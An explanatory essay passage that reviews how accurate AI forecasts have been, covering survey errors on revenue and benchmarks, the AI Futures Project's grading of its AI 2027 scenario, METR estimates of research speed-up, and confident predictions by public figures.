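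Forecasters made their biggest error on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the corrected figure would give only $19.2 billion. Even Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted only about $17 billion. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about tests and much too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of the mistake people are usually said to make.

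### Grading a scenario

A scenario makes dozens of linked predictions, so it is harder to score than a list of questions. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (2026) that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, and unlikely to happen exactly as written, but is more useful to test.

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he published in 2021. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that had not appeared. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is a sympathetic judge.

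In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, the group estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. If something predicted to take eight months took twelve, for example, the pace would be 8/12, or 67%. The group averaged the results within each category, such as revenue or computing power, then combined the categories and reported an overall pace of about 65%.

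That figure depends heavily on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power a less direct sign of how capable AI has become.

The results also depended on what was compared. The METR time horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* path from the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were clearly behind the scenario, which predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion.

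The forecast of how much AI would speed up research scored especially badly. The group had published *AI 2027* before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. It later decided that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that AI only reached the level it had assumed late in the year. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the low score mostly reflected this revised starting point rather than slow growth since.

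The group also used the grade to make a new forecast. In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. At 65% of that pace, 21 months becomes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which moves the automation of coding to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. But METR's November report on Anthropic suggested that AI's effect on research had since moved ahead of the scenario. A grade based on one year can go out of date before the next year ends.

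### How much AI would speed up research

Forecasts of AI's effect on research in 2026 were too low if METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) put the speed-up at that time at 1.15 to 1.2 times.

Greenblatt thought AI was already making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic effectively 1.6 times as fast, but engineering is only one of the things AI progress depends on. The AI Futures Project told Todd it had a similar estimate of how much more productive AI was making researchers.

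METR's figures for October imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That 70% gain is more than twice the 30% at the top of Greenblatt's range. But METR's result is itself an estimate, so the miss is less clear than a wrong forecast of a test score would be. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.24 times as fast, which is what Greenblatt expected. He had also said that Anthropic was probably gaining more from AI than its competitors, so its figure should be higher than the industry's.

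METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters about the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the experts thought it more likely. A doubling at one company favours the experts, but neither group can be scored yet because the question is still open.

### Confident dates from prominent people

The forecasters above mostly gave probabilities or ranges. Well-known scientists and executives tend to name a date and sound sure of it.

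| Speaker and year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | False for the job as a whole |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | False |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False in the sense that matters |
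| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Open |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also said that people should stop training radiologists, though he added that it might take ten years. Ten years have now passed, and AI can match radiologists at some kinds of image reading, but hospitals still need them. Following his advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also decide which scans to do, interpret them in light of a patient's history and advise other doctors.

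Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. By then Musk was using the same phrase about superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything. He said it might arrive in 2025 and, if not, "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026.

The verdicts on Musk's 2024 claim and on Amodei's come from jessicata, who argues that counting the lines AI writes is the wrong way to measure its share of the work. Even by that measure, Amodei's forecast was too early, though for his own company it was off by months rather than decades. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after his deadline, and Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies do.

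Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and able to work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of this at about 6%, but praised the company for making a prediction at all. METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't built powerful AI by October 2026.

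Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked were too optimistic, which she attributes partly to who chooses to make them. Some sceptics made correct predictions. Gary Marcus, for example, said that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would complete more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

### Too slow on tests, too fast in the world?

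The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except possibly on revenue.

Revenue is an important exception, though, because it is one of the best measures of whether people find AI useful. Forecasters' tendency to underestimate test scores has also weakened. They greatly underestimated scores in 2021 and 2022, but in 2025 they overestimated one of five and were nearly exact on two others.

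The pattern also partly reflects who made which forecasts. Most underestimates of test scores came from forecasters recruited to answer a fixed list of questions. Many of the early dates for AI in the real world came from public figures who chose their own subjects and often had something to sell. In the 2025 survey, the same people answered both kinds of question, and their forecasts were about right on tests, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

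By August 2026, AI was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts for the year in mathematics, but not in organising events. In January, she had listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published in August, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the mathematics Olympiad. But she couldn't find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, which was on her easier list, and AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

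Her scoring was informal, with help from two AI models, and she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. But the contrast fits the other results. People have underestimated AI on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, and have expected it to handle whole jobs sooner than it could when mistakes have serious consequences and nobody corrects them. Companies will pay for AI that does only the first kind of work, so AI revenue can grow rapidly while radiologists keep their jobs. AI research includes both kinds of work, and on this evidence a forecaster could easily set the date for automated coding too late and the date for a superhuman AI researcher too early.

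### From next year to the next few decades

Accuracy usually falls as forecasts reach further ahead. *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes the evidence. In Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy declined towards chance at about five years. His later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, who were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were looking 100 days ahead.

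Accuracy declines more slowly for some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell more slowly for nuclear weapons than for borders. Both subjects change slowly and have a long history to learn from, but neither is true of self-improving AI.

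The older forecasts of ten years or more that Muehlhauser reviewed in 2019 were too vague to show whether long-range forecasting works. So nobody can point to a good record of forecasting twenty years ahead, though that doesn't prove people can't do it.

Accuracy on short-range questions may not show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

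In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project observed that the survey's participants gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on test scores, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But participants who gave later dates were about as accurate, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differed in this way when Lifland expected AGI around 2031 and Erdil thought it was decades away.

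Test questions would be more useful if the two sides expected different answers, such as whether AI can complete a month-long research project without help, but these are harder to write and judge. Even a simple measure can become unreliable when it is needed to check a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% METR time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she already thought her software forecasts were much too cautious, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to tell how wrong she was.

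Short-range scores can give a rough idea of how much error to allow for. Suppose a forecaster has correctly identified every step to self-improving AI and expects them to take ten years. If progress runs at 65% of the expected pace, as the AI Futures Project found for *AI 2027* in early 2026, the wait becomes about 15 years. If progress runs 50% faster than expected, the upper end of Cotra's estimate a few months later, the wait is less than seven years. Missing a step could add far more time than either error in pace.
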